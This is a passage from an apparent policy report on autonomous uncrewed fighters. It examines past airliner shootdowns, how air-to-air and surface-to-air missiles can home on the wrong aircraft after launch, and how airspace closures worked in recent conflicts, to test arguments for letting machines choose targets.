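The investigators never fully explained the reports that the airliner was descending. The large screen could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on each operator's small display. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have read out the distance, which was falling, and that others took it for the altitude. Navy medical experts thought that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The officer advising Rogers passed on the reports without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown that the airliner was climbing.

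A reused track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship had given it. A British warship soon gave the number 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots some 200 kilometres away, and an operator aboard the Vincennes briefly called up that track. The crew later reported that their target had been flying at 445 knots, but its real speed was 383. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and the inquiry ruled out the possibility that two aircraft had shared the number 4131.

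Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after the first radar contact. He had known of a possible threat for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. The airliner was inside its assigned air corridor, 15 kilometres from the ship, when two missiles hit it and killed all 290 people aboard.

The American frigate Sides, about 33 kilometres from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its sailors said they had recognised it as a routine airliner and told an officer, but the officer did not remember being told. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would take it past his ship. Rogers did not have that reassurance, because the aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes.

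Fogarty and his superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either mistake was decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was closing on the ship and did not answer. All three considered the decision to fire reasonable.

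Crowe's first public account had repeated the crew's errors. He said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside the air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Navy disciplined nobody, and the defense secretary promised psychological tests for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, the newspaper reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting responsibility.

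Aegis measured the altitude correctly but displayed it badly, and Crowe himself wanted engineers to redesign the displays. The headline of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, prompted by early leaks from the inquiry, therefore divides the blame too simply. Crowe also pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. A machine in Rogers's place would have had the right altitude but would not have identified the aircraft as an Airbus.

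### Three airliners hit by launchers on land

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines 17, a Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, and killed all 298 people aboard. The airliner was cruising at 33,000 feet over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. Ukraine had left the airspace open above 32,000 feet. The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon as a Buk, a Russian-made air-defence missile. International prosecutors traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and placed the launch in a field roughly 25 kilometres from where the missile hit.

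Investigators never publicly identified the crew that shot down MH17, so it is not known what they saw or how long they had to decide. A Buk launcher can find and attack a target with its own radar, but when it operates alone it lacks the wider picture that a complete battery gets from its other vehicles. Separatists had shot down a Ukrainian military transport three days earlier. A Dutch court accepted in 2022 that the crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but it held that this did not excuse the men who had obtained and deployed the launcher. It sentenced two Russians and a Ukrainian to life imprisonment in their absence. ICAO's council and the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible in 2025, and Russia appealed the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice.

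Ukraine International 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. According to Iran's accident investigators, the crew of a Tor short-range missile launcher had moved it that night and failed to realign its radar with north. The error was about 105 degrees, so the airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be a low-flying object approaching Tehran from the south-west.

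The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the command centre. He fired less than a minute after detecting the airliner, without the required permission, and fired again about half a minute later. All 176 people aboard died. A Canadian government team found no evidence of a premeditated attack but blamed Iranian commanders for recklessness and poor planning. In 2023 an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces, and Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine sued Iran at the International Court of Justice.

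Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, an Embraer 190 from Baku, was approaching Grozny in southern Russia on 25 December 2024 while Russian air defence crews were on alert for Ukrainian drones. Missile fragments damaged the plane, which crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

The most detailed account is a leaked statement by the captain in charge of a Pantsir, a short-range air-defence vehicle. The Insider obtained a recorded phone call in which he confirmed writing it (*Russian officer's report on December passenger plane strike published by Azerbaijani media*). Minval, the Azerbaijani outlet that first received the leak, could authenticate only the accompanying voice messages, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian officer admits to downing Azerbaijani airliner in reported leak*.

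According to the statement, the Pantsir's radar detected a target at 08:11. Two minutes later the target was 7 kilometres away, 490 metres up and flying at 118 metres per second. Fog blocked the optical sight, and the crew reported this to the command post. An officer there nevertheless ordered the captain by mobile phone to destroy the target, and the crew launched a missile at 08:13:33. The fire-control system then indicated a miss, so the captain ordered a second shot.

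The target's speed of 432 km/h should have raised doubts that it was a drone, since it is about twice that of a typical propeller-driven attack drone. By the captain's own figures, the target was also climbing and moving away from the launcher. The Insider argues that the military had every indication that people were aboard, because drones do not fly that fast at an altitude of 8 kilometres. But the 8,000 metres in the statement is the distance to the target, and its altitude at the second launch was 1,300 metres.

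The report of a miss was probably misleading too. The aircraft's recorders registered two external impacts, the first at 08:13:31 Moscow time, according to Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash*, which relays Kazakhstan's preliminary investigation. The captain's statement puts the first launch within seconds of that time, although the clocks evidently did not agree exactly. President Putin said in the Kremlin's *Meeting with President of Azerbaijan Ilham Aliyev* (2025) that both missiles had exploded perhaps ten metres from the airliner. If so, the system reported a damaging explosion as a miss, and the crew fired again at an airliner they had already hit.

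Other leaks offer explanations for the misidentification. Caucasian Knot's *Azerbaijani journalists publish names of those involved in AZAL plane crash* summarises an unsourced chronology by Minval, in which the division's radars lost the airliner between 08:09 and 08:13 and the Pantsir crew took their target for a drone. According to an unverified leak in Turan's *Badgering of Russian troops*, launcher commanders had no civil flight schedules and the captain's screen did not mark the aircraft as civilian.

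The official version is vaguer. Putin blamed technical malfunctions and the presence of a Ukrainian drone. Azerbaijan's *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), agreed with Russia in April, attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" and announces a settlement including compensation. That wording is hard to reconcile with an officer receiving an order and having two missiles fired. Azerbaijan dropped its demand that Russia punish those responsible, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*. Kazakh investigators had found damage from metal fragments resembling parts of a warhead but could not establish their origin, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (2025). They had yet to issue their final report.

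No later case of this kind appears to have come to light by early December 2026, but news outlets have reported close calls. In July 2025 Russian crews reportedly mistook an Aeroflot flight from Minsk for a drone and nearly fired on it near Moscow. The Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media describes the incident as unconfirmed in *Russian air defenses reportedly mistake civilian Aeroflot jet for drone*. In autumn 2026 Israel prepared to shoot down a FlyDubai airliner after someone attacked its captain in the cockpit, according to CBS News' *Israel was prepared to shoot down FlyDubai plane after attack on captain*. The Israelis knew what the aircraft was but, as in 1973, had to judge what it might do.

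### Where each engagement failed

The table follows the steps of an attack, from tracking to authorisation. Several of the shootdowns involved more than one error, so each flight appears under the step where the decisive error probably occurred.

| Step that failed | Flight and deaths | Who fired, and from how far | Time available | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | Ukraine International 752: 176 | Iranian Tor on land; at most about 12 km | Under a minute | A misaligned radar made a departing airliner look like an incoming threat; the operator then fired without permission |
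| Identify | Iran Air 655: 290 | American cruiser; 19 km | 3 min 40 s | The crew linked a stray military code to the airliner and reported a descent that never happened |
| Identify | Malaysia Airlines 17: 298 | Russian Buk on land; about 25 km | Unknown | The crew probably took the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft |
| Identify | Azerbaijan Airlines 8243: 38 | Russian Pantsir on land; 7–8 km | About 2½ minutes | The crew apparently took the airliner for a drone and could not see it in fog |
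| Identify and authorise | Korean Air Lines 007: 269 | Soviet fighter; a few km | About 2 hours | Commanders assumed a spy plane; the pilot did not report what he saw |
| Authorise | Libyan Arab Airlines 114: 108 | Israeli fighters; cannon range | About 10 minutes | Commanders approved an attack on an aircraft they knew to be an airliner |

### Shots from the surface and from fighters

Only the Libyan and Korean airliners had strayed off course. The other four were following their flight plans or air traffic controllers' instructions, and the fighting had spread to their routes or airports. Better navigation would not have saved them, and a commander cannot assume that an aircraft in a combat area has no legitimate reason to be there.

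The four surface crews were responsible for 802 of the 1,179 deaths. They were defending a ship, a city or an area of ground that could not get out of the way, so waiting for certainty could have got them killed if the target had been hostile. Three of the crews were near airports, where airliners climb, descend and turn. At least two of the crews on land also had poor communications.

A fighter pilot can fly closer to an aircraft, look at it, signal to it and follow it. The Israeli and Soviet pilots did this and saw the airliners well enough to recognise a civil type. The airliners were shot down because commanders ordered an attack anyway, or because nobody asked the pilot what he could see. These cases are therefore poor examples of misidentification beyond visual range, the mistake that critics of autonomous fighters fear most.

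The wingman with an unidentified track 80 kilometres away is in some ways in a similar position to the surface crews, and it would fire from more than three times as far away as the Buk did. But it may also have data from several other aircraft, and it can turn away. Rogers had to consider the lives of his crew, whereas a commander can send an uncrewed wingman to take a closer look and accept that it might not return. This advantage disappears if the wingman is protecting a tanker or a crewed fighter, because hesitation would then put people at risk.

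The six cases are also weak evidence of how often people make such mistakes, because crews who correctly hold their fire seldom attract an inquiry. Fogarty's report gives a rare indication of the rate, with at least 1,775 commercial flights passing through Omani air traffic control in one week of July 1988. If traffic was similar all year, the one airliner lost during the first year of American convoys in the Gulf was about one in 90,000 flights. Most of those flights never came near an American warship, so the error rate per encounter was higher, but it could still be hard for a machine to beat.

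### What a machine with fixed rules might have done

As with the objects shot down in February 2023, whether a machine would have fired in most of these cases depends on its rules. Suppose it could attack any unidentified aircraft that entered a forbidden area or approached a ship and ignored warnings. It would have fired on the Libyan and Korean airliners. It would probably also have fired on Iran Air 655, and sooner than Rogers did, since the aircraft had already ignored several warnings when it was 37 kilometres away and he held his fire.

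A machine allowed to attack only aircraft it had positively recognised as military types would have spared the Libyan airliner, and probably the Korean one. A Boeing 747 is about 70 metres long and an RC-135 a little over 40, a difference that good sensors should detect at close range. But the Israeli and Soviet commanders wanted to stop an intruder, whatever its type. If they had written the machine's rules, they might have left out this restriction.

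Iran Air 655 is the best case for automation, because the crew misread data that had been recorded correctly. Software working from the Aegis track would have detected neither a military code nor a descent. The ship's automatic rule for labelling unknown tracks as "assumed enemy" applied only above 55,000 feet and at 1,150 knots or more, and the airliner was far below both figures. Crowe's argument supports the opposite conclusion, because if an unidentified aircraft that closes in and does not answer must count as a threat, a machine with perfect data would have fired too. Automation would have prevented the crew's errors, but it would not have changed the standing order to treat every flight from Iran as a suspected enemy.

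Malaysia Airlines 17 was flying straight and level at airliner height with its transponder on. An autonomous weapon that could read civil transponders and was programmed to spare any aircraft using one would have held fire, but one that relied only on the lack of a friendly reply would have attacked. The second weapon would probably have attacked Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 too. A rule based on civil signals might not have protected that airliner, because it had lost its satellite navigation and stopped broadcasting its position. A rule against firing at anything above a set speed could have saved it, but it would also have let faster drones through.

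An autonomous launcher could have done more harm than the Tor crew that shot down Flight 752 in Tehran. It would have had the same misaligned radar, and unless it checked its bearings against known traffic, each later departure on the same route would also have looked like an incoming attack. The human operator fired on one airliner, but an autonomous launcher might have kept firing on others until somebody switched it off, and a fleet with the same software fault could repeat a mistake in several places at once. A launcher designed to hold fire without permission from headquarters would have spared Flight 752, because the crew's message to headquarters never got through. That launcher would be semi-autonomous, however, so the example supports keeping human authorisation and building the requirement into the machine.

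The six cases are weaker evidence against autonomous fighters than the death toll suggests. None involved a machine that chose its own target or a fighter shooting beyond visual range, and human approval did not save any of the airliners. The case against autonomy rests more on what went wrong before the decision to fire. Missing civil flight data, a misaligned radar or an order to presume hostility would mislead a machine as easily as a crew, and a machine might be less likely than a person to suggest another explanation, as one officer aboard the Vincennes did. Requiring positive recognition of a military type, and never treating silence as proof of hostility, would reduce that danger but also rule out many of the long-range shots for which air forces want autonomous fighters.

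## What the missile decides after launch

Requiring positive recognition of a military type protects airliners only if the missile hits the aircraft that someone recognised. A long-range air-to-air missile can fly for more than a minute, and the small radar in its nose that guides it over the last few kilometres may find a different aircraft.

### From launch to impact

The launching aircraft's computer predicts where the target will be if it keeps its course and speed, and the missile flies towards that point. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the missile's movement, so it can hold its path without any outside signal. The launching aircraft, or another one, keeps tracking the target and sends corrections by radio. If the target turns, the predicted point moves and the missile turns towards it.

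Near that point the missile switches on its seeker, the radar in its nose. The seeker searches around the expected position, locks on to an echo and follows it while the missile steers for a collision. A fuse sets off the warhead when the missile is close enough. The AIM-120 uses this method, called active homing. In the older semi-active method the seeker has a receiver but no transmitter, so a radar on the launching aircraft or on the ground must keep illuminating the target.

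A seeker measures an object's direction, distance, closing speed and echo strength, none of which establishes whose aircraft it is. The launching aircraft normally carries the equipment for IFF queries, and the seeker does not receive the frequency on which airliners broadcast their identity. In principle a seeker could try some of the recognition methods described earlier, such as measuring engine blades, but it has a small antenna, a weak transmitter and only seconds to work. Which of these methods current missiles attempt, if any, is secret.

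The missile's software can still ignore echoes that are far from the predicted position or closing at the wrong speed. If a missile is flying at 1,000 metres per second towards a fighter that is approaching at 250, the closing speed should be about 1,250 metres per second. An airliner flying away at 250 would have a closing speed of only 750, so the software could reject it. An airliner on the same course and at the same speed as the fighter would pass this test.

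### Forty seconds without an update

The wingman's shot at 80 kilometres shows what can happen when the corrections stop. If the missile averages 1,000 metres per second and the target approaches at 250, they meet after 64 seconds. If the seeker switches on when they should be 15 kilometres apart, it does so 52 seconds after launch, 12 seconds before impact. If jamming cuts the radio link 12 seconds after launch, the missile flies towards the last predicted point for 40 seconds before it starts to search.

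The target flies 10 kilometres in that time. If it held its course, the seeker should find it where the computer predicted. If it turned at a right angle as soon as the link failed, it is about 14 kilometres from the predicted point.

A radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's diameter. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres and an antenna 17 centimetres across, about what fits inside an AIM-120, the beam is about 10 degrees wide. At a distance *R* it is 2*R* tan 5° across, or about 2.6 kilometres when *R* is 15 kilometres. Another aircraft may well be inside it, since air traffic controllers can let airliners cross with only 300 metres between them vertically. To search 10 kilometres to either side of the predicted point from 15 kilometres away, the seeker would have to sweep through about 67 degrees.

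The area the target could have reached grows with the square of the time since the last update, from about 20 square kilometres after 10 seconds to about 314 after 40. If designers set strict limits on what the software accepts as the target, the missile will probably miss a target that has turned. Looser limits make it more likely to find the target but also more likely to accept some other aircraft. A fighter that may have turned could show any closing speed from 750 to 1,250 metres per second, a range that also includes almost every airliner nearby.

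While the link works, a pilot who notices an airliner near the point the missile is flying toward may be able to steer the missile elsewhere. If the link is cut, the missile continues to the last point it received, unless it is designed to self-destruct.

### Siberia Airlines 1812

On 4 October 2001 a missile shot down an airliner that nobody had decided to attack. Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk at 11,100 metres over the Black Sea while Ukrainian forces in Crimea were firing at target drones. A missile from an S-200, a large Soviet-designed air-defence system, missed its drone, homed in on the airliner and exploded about 15 metres above it, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, which quotes the official investigation. All 78 people aboard died.

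The airliner was about 240 kilometres from the launch site. Kyiv Post's *Anatomy of a disaster* quotes a Ukrainian military spokesman as saying that the launches should have stayed within 39 kilometres and that the closed airspace extended about 90 kilometres out to sea. A former Ukrainian security officer, Serhiy Balabanov, later put the second figure at 180 kilometres. In either case, the missile could fly well beyond the closed area.

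Ukraine at first denied responsibility. The defence minister, who had tried to prove that a missile strike was impossible, then admitted that he had never doubted there had been one, BreakingNews.ie reported. A year later the head of Ukraine's commission said that a Ukrainian missile had accidentally destroyed the airliner, according to RFE/RL (2002), which also mentions American satellite images of a missile plume heading towards the plane. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash* reports that a Kyiv appeals court nevertheless found that Russian investigators had not proved their case, although it did not consider what else had caused the crash. The government's lawyer argued, among other things, that the investigators had miscalculated how far the missile could have flown.

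However, the distance is plausible. *Almaz 5V21/28 / S-200VE Vega* (Kopp, 2009) gives this type of missile a range of 240 kilometres and a typical cruising speed of 1,400 metres per second. At that speed, the missile would need just under three minutes to cover the distance, and the Kyiv Post's timeline puts about three minutes between launch and explosion. Together with the admissions, this makes the missile by far the most likely cause.

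How the missile came to home on the airliner is less clear. Sergei Boyko, a Russian investigator, told a Russian newspaper in 2016 that the drone and the airliner overlapped on the Ukrainian radar and that the missile re-aimed at the larger object after launch (Investigative Committee of Russia, *Интервью старшего следователя-криминалиста Южного следственного управления на транспорте Сергея Бойко*). In the same interview, Balabanov said instead that the battery's radar detected the airliner and mistook it for the drone because the two were flying at similar speeds. The CIA's *Senior Executive Intelligence Brief* (2001) likewise reported that Russian experts blamed a radar that had locked on to the wrong target.

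The S-200's seeker is semi-active, so it can follow only what the radar on the ground illuminates, and that radar must therefore have been pointing at the airliner. This could happen without anyone noticing if the drone and the airliner lay in the same direction, because the beam continues past the drone. A beam one degree wide is about 4 kilometres across at 240 kilometres.

Kopp writes that the seeker must lock on before the missile leaves the launcher, but CSIS's *S-200 (SA-5 Gammon)* describes the ground radar guiding the missile until the seeker switches on. If Kopp is right, either the crew launched at the wrong echo or the seeker lost the drone in flight and then locked on to the airliner. According to the Kyiv Post, the crew was also using a new targeting radar and an automatic link that passed its data to the missile battery, so the mistake could have started there.

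Balabanov added that the crew reported the loss of guidance and asked the general in charge to order the missile's self-destruction, but the general argued with them and gave no order. The interview is a partisan source, because the Russian state used it to draw parallels with the loss of Malaysia Airlines 17. Kopp says only that some sources credit the S-200 with a radio command for self-destruction. If it had one, people had perhaps two minutes to correct the error but did not do so.

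### The Russian Il-20

Syria fired the same type of missile, an S-200, on the evening of 17 September 2018, after Israeli fighters attacked targets near Latakia. It hit a reconnaissance aircraft from Russia, Syria's ally, as the plane, an Il-20, was returning to its base nearby. All 15 people aboard died, according to CSIS's *Syrian Air Defenses Shoot Down Russian Aircraft*.

Russia blamed Israel. The next day Igor Konashenkov, the defence ministry's spokesman, said Israeli F-16s had used the Il-20 as cover and the missile had hit it because it reflected far more radar energy than an F-16, the Russian state agency TASS reported. Six days later he presented data from a Russian radar in Syria and said the missile had been heading for an Israeli jet when it changed course and "locked on a target with a larger radar cross-section and slower speed", in the words of the Iranian broadcaster Press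 TV (2018).

*Israel rejects Russian claims* (Hacohen, 2018) reports that the Israeli military denied that its jets had hidden behind anyone and said they were back in Israeli airspace by then. The military accused the Syrian batteries of firing "indiscriminately" without checking for Russian aircraft (The Moscow Times, 2018).

If Russia is right, the missile switched targets after launch, whereas Israel's version puts the failure before launch, because the Syrians decided to fire without knowing what was in the air. Russia's version has a technical weakness. A seeker like this one separates echoes partly by their closing speed, so the slower Il-20 should have been easier to exclude, unless the missile had already lost the fighter and was searching again. Both governments had an interest in their own version, and no independent investigator appears to have published the missile's flight data.

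On either account, the missile could not recognise a friendly aircraft. Kopp places the S-200's IFF equipment in the battery's command post. A week after the loss, Russia promised Syria newer S-300 batteries with IFF equipment that was supposed to stop them from targeting Russian aircraft. That equipment would help a crew decide whether to launch, but it would not stop a missile from later drifting on to another echo.

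### What carries over to air-launched missiles

An air-launched missile also homes on an echo, and a second aircraft in the beam can cause the same kind of error. The missile may still be dangerous after its intended target is destroyed or lost, since it may still have speed and a working seeker. Any area closed to civil traffic must also account for the missile's full reach, because Zając's uncrewed fighter could operate as ordered and stay inside its zone while its missile flew out of it.

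Air-to-air missiles usually fly shorter distances than the S-200's missile, which weighs seven or eight tonnes and has enough power on board for about 200 seconds, according to Kopp. An AIM-120 weighs about 160 kilograms and slows down soon after its motor burns out, so it could not miss a drone and then hit an airliner 200 kilometres farther on. The difference in range is shrinking, however, because Russia's R-37M air-to-air missile reportedly reaches 300 kilometres or more.

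The S-200 needs a ground radar to illuminate the target until impact, so a crew could in principle switch that radar off and leave the seeker with nothing to follow. An AIM-120 uses active homing, meaning it has its own transmitter, so the fighter can turn away after launch. This protects the pilot, but the missile can then lock on to an aircraft that the fighter's radar is not observing.

Modern seekers are much better at separating echoes than a 1960s design, and a fighter can send its missile corrections, which the S-200 crews apparently could not do. The two cases show that a missile can reach the wrong aircraft, but because of these differences they can't be used to estimate how often an AIM-120 would.

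### Homing missiles as a precedent

Deptula and Hammes cite self-homing missiles among the precedents for autonomous weapons. In the Atlantic Council article, Hammes adds that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than many people expect. A missile that locks on after launch selects a radar echo as its target without a human approving the choice.

The Pentagon's directive still treats such missiles as semi-autonomous, because the seeker only has to find the chosen target again. Crews must use them in a way that makes it likely that once the seeker switches on, it will find only targets an operator has selected. A missile that has flown for 40 seconds without corrections may no longer meet that condition, and one that a pilot fires into a patch of sky without a track does not meet it even at launch.

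A patrolling wingman has far more to choose from than the missile. The table compares the area covered in the missile's 12-second search with that covered in a four-hour patrol, using a radar that scans a 120-degree sector out to 80 kilometres. The areas do not account for height.

| Weapon | What a person has chosen | Length of search | Area under search at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-to-air missile with recent corrections | One aircraft | 12 seconds | About 20 km² |
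| The same missile after 40 seconds without corrections | One aircraft, which may have moved away | 12 seconds | About 130 km², if the seeker sweeps 67 degrees |
| Patrolling wingman | A zone and a kind of target | 4 hours | About 6,700 km² |

If there are 20 civil aircraft in 100,000 square kilometres of sky, the chance that one is in the missile's search area is about 1 in 250 with recent corrections and about 1 in 40 without them. The wingman's radar would cover between one and two civil aircraft at any moment, and dozens would pass through during the patrol. Real traffic follows routes and is much denser in some places than in others, but the wingman's task still differs from the missile's because it has to decide whether there is a target at all.

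Deptula sees an advantage in long patrols because uncrewed aircraft can usually stay up longer than crewed ones, which gives them more time to observe before anyone uses force. The argument is a good one when the drone can spend that time on one object. But a fast aircraft may cross the wingman's radar coverage in minutes, and each new track is another opportunity for a mistake. Long observation also did not prevent the mistake in Kabul.

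The Captor mine, which the US Navy has had since 1979, is a better precedent for Hammes's argument than air-to-air missiles. It holds a torpedo on the seabed and releases it when its sensors detect a designated kind of target within range. Like the patrolling wingman, it waits for a long time, and nobody picks the individual target. However, Captor attacks submarines, and hardly any submarines carry civilians. A fighter-hunting drone would be comparably defensible only in airspace where hardly any aircraft carry civilians.

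The precedent supports a narrower use than a free patrol. A pilot might order the wingman to attack any fighter its radar finds within a particular area of 20 square kilometres during the next 30 seconds, because enemy fighters were there a moment ago. That could count as an autonomous engagement, but it would pose roughly the same risk as a missile that forces already use, and the wingman has a larger antenna and more ways to identify what it finds. The comparison weakens as the area or time increases.

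### The same search over land

Some ground-attack weapons do not search for targets. A soldier with a Javelin locks its infrared seeker on to a tank before firing, and a missile aimed at a bridge needs only coordinates. The Harpy, which searches for radars, is more like the patrolling wingman. Hammes notes that its successor, the Harop, adds visual and infrared sensors.

When a weapon does have to find a moving target again, one clear advantage of attacking on the ground is the smaller search area. A tank driving at 10 metres per second covers 400 metres in 40 seconds, so it must be somewhere within about half a square kilometre. The aircraft covers 10 kilometres in that time and could be anywhere within 314 square kilometres.

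The smaller area may nevertheless hold far more objects. In a city with 1,000 vehicles per square kilometre, half a square kilometre contains about 500, along with people whom the sensor may not detect. At the traffic density assumed above, the 314 square kilometres of sky would contain an average of 0.06 civil aircraft. In an empty desert there would be no other vehicles, so searching for the tank again would be safer than searching for the fighter.

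A ground-attack weapon with a camera can also compare its camera image with a stored picture of the target, or send the image to an operator if the link works. A person could not recognise a target as easily from the radar data of an air-to-air missile. Some air-to-air missiles have infrared seekers that form images, but mostly at shorter range.

Britain's use of the Brimstone missile tested how far a force would let a missile search for its own targets over land. Its designers meant it for columns of Soviet tanks, and its radar can search a set area for armoured vehicles and ignore cars. For Afghanistan, where civilians and fighters shared the roads, the Royal Air Force introduced a version in 2008 with an added laser sensor, so the crew could mark the exact vehicle it wanted to hit.

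## Civil aircraft in war zones and the effect of closing airspace

The Royal Air Force could not keep civilians off Afghan roads, so it changed its missile. A government can clear civil aircraft from the sky far more easily, and Zając's argument depends on that, because an uncrewed fighter cannot shoot down airliners where none are flying. However, the official status of an airspace is a poor guide to what is flying in it. On 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the airspace of the United Arab Emirates was technically open but had no airline traffic. Ten days later, Qatar's airspace was closed, yet 16 Qatar Airways flights were due to leave Doha. Both examples come from *Airspace closures following Israeli and US strikes on Iran* (2026), a running log by the flight-tracking company Flightradar24.

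### Who can close the sky

A government controls the airspace above its land and coastal waters, out to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres). To close it, the aviation authority publishes a notice to pilots, usually called a NOTAM, giving the area, heights and times. Air traffic controllers then turn away new flights and direct aircraft already inside to land or leave.

Farther out to sea, no government may forbid flights, even where it provides air traffic control. It can only warn pilots of danger and rely on them to stay away. The US Naval War College's *Maritime Operational Zones* (2013) defines such zones as areas in which a nation "purports to restrict" other users' freedom to sail or fly, which leaves open whether the nation has the right to do so.

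Regulators can also restrict their own countries' airlines. During the Gulf conflict of 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advised airlines in *Airspace of the Middle East and Persian Gulf* to avoid Iran, Iraq and Lebanon at all altitudes and to be careful over eight other countries. An airline may stay away without such advice, or keep flying if its own regulator allows it.

As a result, dangerous airspace often remains open. On 24 November, the *World Airspace Risk Summary* (2026) from OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people who run international flights, listed eight countries as airspace that operators should avoid entirely. Only Ukraine had closed its airspace to all civil flights.

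Closures also have exceptions. Israel admitted civil flights that had prior permission, and Iran later did the same. The Emirates used emergency control zones, which let the authorities open and shut routes at short notice. On 2 March, 16 Etihad flights left Abu Dhabi within about three hours before the routes were shut again. An autonomous aircraft patrolling closed airspace would need an up-to-date list of permitted flights, because some of the aircraft there could be civilian.

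### Half an hour over the Gulf

The first morning of the war with Iran shows how quickly civil aircraft can leave a war zone. At 06:45 UTC, with news outlets already reporting explosions in Tehran, Flightradar24 noted that Iran had closed its airspace and Israel had closed its airspace to flights without permission. Twenty minutes later, aircraft were leaving Iraq or circling outside it, although Iraq had not yet published a notice. By 07:15 the skies over Iran, Iraq, Jordan and Israel were mostly empty. Bahrain and Qatar had closed their airspace by 09:09, and airliners that had been circling over the Persian Gulf flew south.

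This supports Zając's premise for most of a war but not for its first half hour, when fighters were attacking while airliners were still leaving the airspace. Those airliners were also diverting from their planned routes, so software that recognised civil traffic by its routes would have flagged them as suspicious.

Closing one area of airspace can make a neighbouring one busier. In its November update, OPSGROUP reports heavy congestion in Saudi airspace. Airlines go there to avoid the closures and dangers farther north, even though Saudi Arabia is itself on the list of eight because of missile and drone attacks from Yemen. Other flights cross Afghanistan, which has no air traffic control. Traffic just outside a closed zone may therefore be denser than in peacetime, and a stray missile could reach it.

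Crews in the region also report losing satellite navigation completely on arrival or departure. An airliner that loses it could drift into a closed zone without the crew knowing.

### Why governments delay

Closing airspace can reveal a planned attack. India shut airspace near the Pakistani border from 15:30 UTC on 6 May 2025, officially for air exercises, according to ch-aviation's *India, Pakistan close parts of airspace as conflict rages*. It struck Pakistan about four hours later. The Indian news site Onmanorama (2025) reported that signs of the operation were visible in air traffic at least 90 minutes beforehand, beginning with an airliner that left Amritsar. Hobbyists who track flights online did not realise what was coming, but an enemy air force might have. A government that wants surprise therefore has a reason to let airliners fly until the last moment. The country about to be attacked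 may not know that it needs to close its airspace.

Money is another reason to keep airspace open. Pakistan earns overflight fees that can reach hundreds of dollars per flight, according to The Financial Express. When airspace closes, airlines pay for the detours. Pakistan's 2019 closure cost Indian carriers about $60 million over four months, and Air India estimated that a year-long ban from 2025 could cost it around $600 million, AirInsight reports.

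Closing airspace may also look like an admission that the government has lost control of it. OPSGROUP warns operators that the authorities of unsafe countries are unlikely to issue reliable guidance. Iran had left its airspace open when one of its own air-defence crews shot down Ukraine International 752, and Malaysia Airlines 17 was shot down at an altitude that Ukraine still allowed.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

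The air battle that followed India's strikes early on 7 May 2025, local time, is the best recent test of the premise. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, told Reuters that it was the first big air contest of the modern era in which both sides used weapons beyond visual range (RNZ, 2025). Pakistani officials put the Indian force at about 70 aircraft, a figure India has not confirmed. The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor* summarises a Swiss study which found that India had expected Pakistan's Chinese-made PL-15 missiles to reach 150 kilometres, but they reached 200. Visual evidence confirmed the loss of at least three Indian fighters.

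Pakistan said 57 international flights were in its airspace when India struck, according to The Independent. The number is probably a little high. Unnamed aviation officials quoted in UrduPoint's *Indian Aggression* divided the 57 into 10 flights that diverted, 7 that were delayed and 40 that were in danger in the air. If the seven delayed flights were still on the ground, about 50 were flying. Pakistan also had a reason to give a high number, since it was complaining to ICAO about India's recklessness. But the figure does not include domestic flights or any of the traffic on the Indian side.

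It is unclear whether those airliners were in closed airspace. According to ch-aviation, Pakistan's first notice closed a large part of its airspace at 18:30 UTC, about an hour before the strikes. Dawn's *Pakistan reopens airspace, India closes 21 airports* describes a complete closure after the confrontation. If ch-aviation is right, dozens of airliners were still over the country about an hour after the first closure took effect.

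Flight-tracking data show some airliners close to the fighting. In an opinion article for the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, the aviation analyst Fahad Masood names nine that were in or near the border region between 19:30 and 19:35 UTC, including flights by Thai Airways, KLM, China Southern and Vietnam Airlines. A Qatar Airways flight was passing south of the Indian city of Bathinda, and a Pakistani military chart placed an Indian Rafale fighter about 35 kilometres from the city.

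Masood accuses Indian controllers of steering the airliners there to shield Indian fighters. The tracks do not support so serious a charge, because they show where the aircraft went but not why, and controllers may have been sending them around closed areas. He also writes that Pakistani pilots passed up shots near airliners. This claim is also partisan, but if true, the pilots were relying on knowledge of individual civil flights rather than on empty airspace.

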